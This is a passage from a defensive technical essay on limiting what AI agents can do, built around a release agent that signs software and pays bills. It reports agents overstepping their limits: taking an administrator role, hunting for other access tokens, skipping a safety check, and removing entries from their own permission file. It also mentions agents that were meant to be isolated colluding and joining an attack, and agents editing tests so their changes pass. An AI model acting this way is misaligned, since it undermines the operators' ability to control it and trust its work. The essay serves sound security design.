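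Anthropic doesn't explain why the agent chose that role. One plausible reason is that an administrator role always works, while a narrow one often takes several attempts to get right. Human engineers take the same shortcut. The case is encouraging about the classifier, but the agent apparently could have assigned the role if nothing had intervened. A fixed rule like Kubernetes' would have blocked the assignment unless the agent was itself an administrator.

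Two examples adapted from Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes show agents getting around a limit without editing any rule. In one, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens. In the other, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried it with an option that skipped the check. Forgotten tokens and options to skip checks are both arrows missing from the graph.

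The clearest account of an agent editing its own rules comes from one user, and nobody appears to have confirmed it independently. In *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, Roli Bosch describes blocking Claude Code from uploading code to outside repositories in order to review everything first. When two uploads failed, Bosch asked the agent how to change the settings "even if temporarily", or to "just do the bash to give you full permission right now". The agent removed two entries from the list of forbidden actions in its settings file, completed both uploads and offered to restore the entries.

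Bosch admits that the message was ambiguous, and it is easy to read it as permission, in which case the agent obeyed its operator. But the limit wasn't separate from the agent, because Bosch had originally set it by asking the agent to edit the same file. If the agent had been unable to edit the file, Bosch could have changed it by hand in a minute, and it would have been clear who had decided. Bosch also runs a business that studies how language models handle constraints, so has some interest in the subject. Developers have also had to fix security flaws involving coding tools' settings files, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55012* (2025) records for one editor.

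Anthropic lets teams keep permission settings under version control with their code. This helps everyone on a team use the same rules, but it may put those rules in a repository that the agent edits. Anthropic's classifier has a rule against an agent modifying its own permission settings, which would presumably apply here. The rule is a sensible extra precaution, but the classifier misses some overreaching actions and doesn't check edits inside the project folder. An operator should test whether the agent can change the settings file, and keep important rules somewhere else.

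Users also create indirect routes themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands, and that many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python. A Python script can edit any file that its account can write to, so such a rule largely defeats a ban on editing the settings file.

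### When AI writes the enforcement point

So far we have assumed that people build the enforcement point, but that is becoming less realistic. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how much of that code enforced permissions or how closely people reviewed it. But a company that writes most of its software this way will probably also have an agent write its payment service, including the code that checks the cap.

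An agent that writes the enforcement point can change its own permissions without editing the rules. It could write a check that compares the wrong numbers, or one that accepts any approval when the approval service is slow to respond. An accidental flaw would do as much harm as a deliberate one. The agent can still write the code, as long as the code doesn't take effect until a person signs it.

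A human signature should cover any change that could alter which requests the enforcement point allows.

| Change | How it could loosen a limit |
|---|---|
| The rules, and the lists they consult | A higher cap, or a new approved supplier |
| The approvers' names and keys | A key that the agent controls |
| The enforcement point's code and the libraries it uses | A check that sometimes passes when it should fail |
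| The tools that build and deploy the enforcement point | A different program from the one people reviewed |
| The tests, the reachability check and its list of arrows | A fault or a path that no longer shows up |

The last row is easy to forget. An agent whose change fails a test may edit the test, and coding agents often have good reasons to edit tests elsewhere in the program.

Most other changes, such as new reports or clearer error messages, don't need this treatment if they sit in a separate program. If they share a program with the permission check, every change to an error message is also a change to the enforcement point, and the person signing will soon stop reading the changes. This is the main reason the company should keep the enforcement point small.

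Letting the agent tighten rules without approval can also cause harm. A rule that refuses every request blocks urgent security fixes, and one that removes a manager from the list of approvers may leave too few for a quorum. Lowering a cap is usually safe, so the company could let the agent lower certain numerical limits for a day at a time and require a signature for any other change.

#### What a reviewer can verify

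If the enforcement point is small, a reviewer can read all of its code. At the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier, 600 lines take two hours, which is reasonable for a program that changes a few times a year. If the build is reproducible, the reviewer can also confirm that the program about to run was built from the source they read.

A reviewer can check the central decision completely. Suppose the payment service allows a payment if the supplier is on the list, the agent's daily grant is current, and the amount is either under the cap or approved by a manager. These four yes-or-no facts give 2^4 = 16 cases. The reviewer can have the program print all 16 and confirm that it allows payment in only three. In those three, the supplier is listed, the grant is current, and either the amount is under the cap, a manager has approved it, or both.

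The code that establishes those four facts is more likely to contain a hidden fault. It has to read the amount correctly, handle different currencies and verify the manager's signature. The reviewer can't list every possible input, but can require the code to use a well-tested signature library instead of one the agent has written. A person should also write the tests for what the service must refuse, such as a payment of $20,001 without approval or an approval that has already been used. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both.

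The company can also replay last year's payments through the old and new versions and list every decision that differs. If the change was only meant to make the service faster, the list should be empty. This finds accidental changes quite well, but it can easily miss a deliberate one that affects very few requests. If the new code wrongly allows one request in a billion, perhaps those with a particular invoice number, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including one.

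For code as simple as this, engineers can sometimes improve on manual review by using a program that searches for any input that violates a stated condition, such as "no payment over the cap without a valid approval". If the program proves that no such input exists, the reviewer can spend less time on the code and more on checking that the condition matches what the managers meant. The agent can write the proof, because a small, independent checker can verify it. A person has to write the condition, or at least read it closely, because proving the wrong condition doesn't show that the code enforces the intended one.

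No review can rule out kinds of flaws that nobody thought to look for. A second model may find some flaws that people miss and, as with payments, could block a change. The version in use should check the signature on its replacement before handing over, and the company should keep a signed copy of the old version. If the new version turns out to allow too much, two people can then restore the old one, which they have already read.

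## An example deployment and what each compromise would allow

The release agent's company can combine these designs so that the agent builds, tests and uploads software and pays ordinary bills on its own, while customers' computers install a public release only if two managers have approved it. The amounts and time limits below are examples.

| Part | Setting | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | Three of five holders sign a list of valid keys each quarter, and each list lasts 120 days | Five people who don't report to one another |
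| Release key | An HSM holds it and signs only for the enforcement point | The release managers, through their approvals |
| Test key | The same HSM signs up to 40 test builds a day automatically | The agent, within the quota |
| Public releases | Two of three release managers approve each one, on separate phones | The release managers |
| Second build | A machine that the agent can't reach rebuilds each public release from the reviewed source | The engineers |
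| Agent's credentials | Each lasts one hour, under a grant that a manager signs every morning | The manager on duty |
| Payments | Approved suppliers only, up to $20,000 each and $30,000 a day | The agent within the limits, the finance manager above them |
| Permission rules | Two managers sign each new version offline | Those two managers |

A customer's computer installs an update only if it passes three checks:

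- Three root key holders have signed the list of valid keys, and the list hasn't expired.
- The release key has signed the update.
- Two different managers have signed an approval record that contains the update's hash.

The enforcement point has already checked the managers' signatures by then. Customers' computers check them again because an attacker inside the company's systems can't switch off a check that runs elsewhere.

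Test builds go only to machines that hold no other logins. If the agent could install one on an administrator's laptop, a bad build might reach the enforcement point from there, and the deployment would fail the reachability check.

### One ordinary release

Suppose the engineers have finished version 8.4, which contains 25 changes.

1. At 08:00 the manager on duty decides that the agent may work today and signs its grant. An automated issuer checks the signature and starts giving the agent one-hour credentials.
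2. Engineers decide whether the source code is sound. Each change needs a signed review from someone who neither wrote it nor asked an agent to write it.
3. The agent builds a test version and asks for a signature. No person decides. The enforcement point checks the agent's credential, the daily quota and the test label in the file's name, and the HSM signs with the test key.
4. When the tests pass, the agent builds the public version and submits it. The second build machine builds it too, and the enforcement point stops the release if the two hashes differ.
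5. The enforcement point sends two managers a page with the version number, the 25 reviews and the test results. They decide separately, and neither sees the other's answer. Each phone signs the approval record.
6. The enforcement point checks both signatures and the other fields of the record, then writes its decision to a log. The HSM signs with the release key.
7. The agent uploads the update and its signatures. Customers' computers make their three checks and install it.

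The agent can delay the release at several points, but it can't publish a file that differs from the one the managers approved.

### A payment over the limit

The agent paid one supplier $18,000 that morning. At 15:00 it requests payment of another supplier's $14,500 invoice. The payment service confirms that the credential is valid, the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is below $20,000. But the payment would bring the day's total to $32,500, so the service rejects it and puts the invoice on hold.

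It then sends the finance manager a page showing the supplier, the account, the amount and the reason for the refusal. The supplier sends her a usage report directly, and the bill is three times last month's. She delays payment and asks the engineers, who find test servers that nobody had switched off. She approves the bill the next morning.

Without the hold, the agent could have resubmitted the bill after midnight, when the day's total resets, and nobody would have looked at it. It could also have paid $12,000 that day and the rest the next day, so the service should accept only an invoice's full amount. Even then, a daily cap limits total losses only if someone is watching. An attacker who controlled the agent over a three-day weekend could spend $90,000, although the money would go to approved suppliers.

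### What each failure allows

Each row of this table assumes that the other parts still work.

| Failure | What becomes possible | For how long | What stops it | How people recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misled | Bad test builds, wrong payments within the caps, and delayed releases | Until someone suspends the grant, plus up to an hour | The second build, the managers' approvals and the payment limits | Suspend the grant, wipe the test machines, ask suppliers for refunds, and start a clean session |
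| Release key misused | Signed files that nobody approved, which customers' computers reject | Until customers receive a new key list, or the old one expires | The managers' signatures, which customers' computers require | Cut off access to the HSM; three root holders then sign a list with a new release key |
| One approver deceived | One valid approval of a bad release | Until the record expires that evening | The other manager's separate decision | Cancel the record, find out what misled the manager, and replace the key if someone stole the phone |
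| Approval display falsified | Two valid approvals of a file that neither manager meant to approve | Until someone repairs the display and the false records expire | The comparison with the second build | Cancel every record signed since the change, repair the display and ask again |
| Permission store altered | Nothing, if the change is unsigned. If managers sign bad rules, higher caps or releases without a second build | Until two managers sign a corrected version | The signature check, and for releases the managers' approvals | Sign the old limits again under a higher version number, and review everything allowed since |
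| Root quorum lost | No new access for anyone, but the company can't replace a stolen key or renew the list | Releases can continue for 29 to 120 days | Spare holders, while no more than two of the five keys are missing | Publish a release containing a new root public key before the list expires |

The root holders would probably discover at a ceremony that they no longer had a quorum. If a quarter has 91 days, the old list then has 120 − 91 = 29 days left. After that, customers' computers reject every update, including security fixes, and each customer has to install a new root public key by hand.

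The company can recover through an ordinary release because a release can replace the program that checks signatures, along with the root public key stored in it. A harmful release can also replace both, so once a customer's computer has installed one, the attacker may control all its future updates, and a new key list from the root holders may have no effect. The company would have to tell those customers to reinstall the software from a source the attacker doesn't control.

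### The smallest combinations of failures

A public release is unapproved if customers' computers install a file that two managers haven't knowingly agreed to publish. The next table assumes that an attacker has already misled the agent and can make it submit or upload any file.

| Further failures needed | Combination |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone takes over the enforcement point |
| 2 | The approval display is false, and the second build machine is compromised |
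| 2 | The approval display is false, and someone can use the release key without the checks |
| 2 | The approval display is false, and managers have signed rules that skip the second build |
| 3 | Two managers are deceived separately, and any one of the other failures in the two-failure rows occurs |
| 3 | Someone steals three root keys |

Compromising the enforcement point removes more protection than compromising any other shared component. The enforcement point compares the builds, produces the page that both managers read and sends requests to the HSM. An attacker who controls it can show the managers version 8.4 while their phones sign a record for a harmful file, and then have the HSM sign that file. The harmful file then passes all three checks on the customer's computer.

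The company can remove this weakness by also sending the file's hash from the second build machine to each manager's phone. The phone signs only if that hash matches the one in the enforcement point's record. An attacker then has to compromise both machines, or one of them and the phones. This takes some engineering work and makes the second build machine a more attractive target, but it is probably the best single improvement to the design.

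A harmful change can still reach customers through an approved release if an engineer misses it during review. The managers can reduce this risk by asking for a second reviewer on changes to sensitive code, such as the function that checks passwords.

### Whether the failures are independent

Common causes matter here as much as they do in a quorum. Suppose the enforcement point and the second build machine each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. If the compromises are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. If the same administrator account can change both machines, and an attacker has a 0.2% chance of stealing it, the chance that both are compromised rises to about 0.21%, which is 21 times as high.

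Components that are separate in the design may also be connected in the running system. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An operator should therefore treat any service that two components can both write to as a possible connection between them.

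For the release agent's company, this means giving the enforcement point and the second build machine different administrators and hosting accounts. If an agent writes code for both, engineers should check whether it has put the same fault in each. The company should also test the separation by trying to pass a file or message between machines that are supposed to have no connection, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that no route exists.

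### Logs that reveal tampering

The company needs a tamper-evident log, one that an intruder can't quietly rewrite, so it keeps its entries in a hash chain:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

Suppose entry 501 records a test signature, entry 502 a payment and entry 503 a public release. If someone changes the payment in entry 502, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 503. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

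An intruder who controls the log's machine could rebuild the chain, so the company sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every ten minutes. If the auditor holds the original h(503), the rewritten log can't reproduce it.

An intruder could still change or delete up to ten minutes of recent entries before the next copy. For public releases, the enforcement point can close this gap by sending the new hash at once and waiting for the auditor's receipt before it asks the HSM to sign. The auditor sees only hashes, which reveal nothing of practical use about the entries or the company's business. The company must also keep copies of the entries elsewhere, because it can use a hash to detect an altered record but not to restore it.

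The chain protects only recorded entries, so an attacker who takes over the enforcement point can sign a harmful file and leave out the entry. A separate program outside the company's network can help by downloading the public update every hour, as a customer would, and comparing its hash with those of the approved releases in the auditor's copy. For this check, the auditor would also need a list of approved hashes, which the managers' phones could send directly.

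Even a perfect log shows a harmful act only after it has happened. Customers' computers check for updates once a day. If those checks are spread evenly through the day, about 4% of customers will have installed a bad release by the time an hourly comparison finds it. The company can have the alarm stop further downloads automatically, but the customers who already installed the release will still need help.

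### Official guidance on agents

The most detailed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the agency wrote with counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

Much of the guidance matches the deployment. Under the guidance, each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and the least access its task requires. People should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or write to logs. In one example that closely resembles the release agent, a company lets an agent install security patches, and a malicious insider also asks it to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions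 allow it.

NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar position in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for minimal, temporary and revocable access and a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try.

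#### Where the guidance asks for more

The joint guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individuals in August. On a strict reading, the company shouldn't have given the release agent either of its jobs.

The company can say that the agent does the routine work and people make the risky decision for public releases, but it can't say the same of a $20,000 payment that nobody approves. If the company pays only ten cloud bills a month, having the finance manager approve each one would take little time, and the official advice is probably right. The payment limits would still help if she approved a false invoice.

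Under the guidance, agents should also supply fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, but the deployment's credentials last an hour. Fresh proof would make a copied credential much less useful to a thief if the agent's key stayed secret. It wouldn't stop a misled agent, because the agent could supply the proof itself.

Agents must also prove that they are running unmodified code, a process called attestation. As with measured software, the company should probably start with its enforcement point.

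For high-stakes actions, the agencies want agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. The deployment has only one agent, and the company could add a second that can block a release but not approve it.

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and should practise responding. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that they should confirm containment before letting agents resume work. The release agent's company would benefit from doing both. Its plan explains how to suspend the agent, but nobody will know whether the manager on duty can do so at night until someone rehearses it.

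Under these practices, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection doesn't count, because an attacker instructed it. That distinction may help investigators, but a manager who sees an unexpected payment can't tell at first whether an attacker instructed it, so the company should suspend the agent in either case and classify the incident later.

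#### Where the guidance asks for less

The joint guidance calls for human approval but doesn't set the number of approvers, require separate devices, or specify what the approver's screen must show. A company could follow it by having one manager click a button on a page that the agent controls. The agencies do recommend signed commands and integrity checks on task definitions, which come closer to an approval record. They don't mention an offline root key or a quorum of people to control it. The omission is understandable because the guidance covers every kind of agent and few agents publish software to thousands of computers, but those protections matter most for the agent in this example.

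NIST argued in an August post that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. The same post warned of approval fatigue, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. As an alternative, it described a "flight plan", in which people approve a range of actions beforehand and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. The deployment uses this approach for test builds but not for public releases, because no range agreed in advance could describe code that nobody has written yet.

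NIST hasn't finished its detailed standards for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public in February how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie that action to a person's authorisation. It drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST acknowledged that existing standards and technology didn't yet fully meet every tenet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (US agencies must now use that term for AI) still lists security controls for single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. A company deploying a release agent now has to choose most of these settings itself, and it can't yet ask an auditor to certify them against a finished NIST standard for agents.
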